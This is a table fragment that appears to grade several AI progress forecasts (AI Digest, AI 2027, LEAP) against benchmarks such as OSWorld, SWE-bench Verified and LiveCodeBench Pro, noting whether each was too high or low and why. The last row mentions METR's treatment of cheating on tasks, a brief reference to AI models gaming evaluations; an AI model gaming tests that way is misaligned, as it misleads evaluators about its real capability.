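| AI Digest, OSWorld | Too low | Stronger | The tasks changed during the year |
| AI Digest, RE-Bench and FrontierMath | About right | Could become too low | Missing tasks on one, a change of tester on the other |
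| AI Digest, SWE-bench Verified | Too high | Weaker, but probably survives | Faulty tests may have limited the scores |
| AI 2027, overall pace by early 2026 | Too fast | Weaker, but probably survives | The result depends on weights and guessed quantities |
| AI 2027, valuation of the leading company | Too fast | No change | The calculation uses rounded dates |
| LEAP, LiveCodeBench Pro | Too low | Stronger | The set had only 15 problems |
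| LEAP, 80% time horizon in 2026 | Probably too low | Stronger | METR's tasks and its treatment of cheating affect the result |
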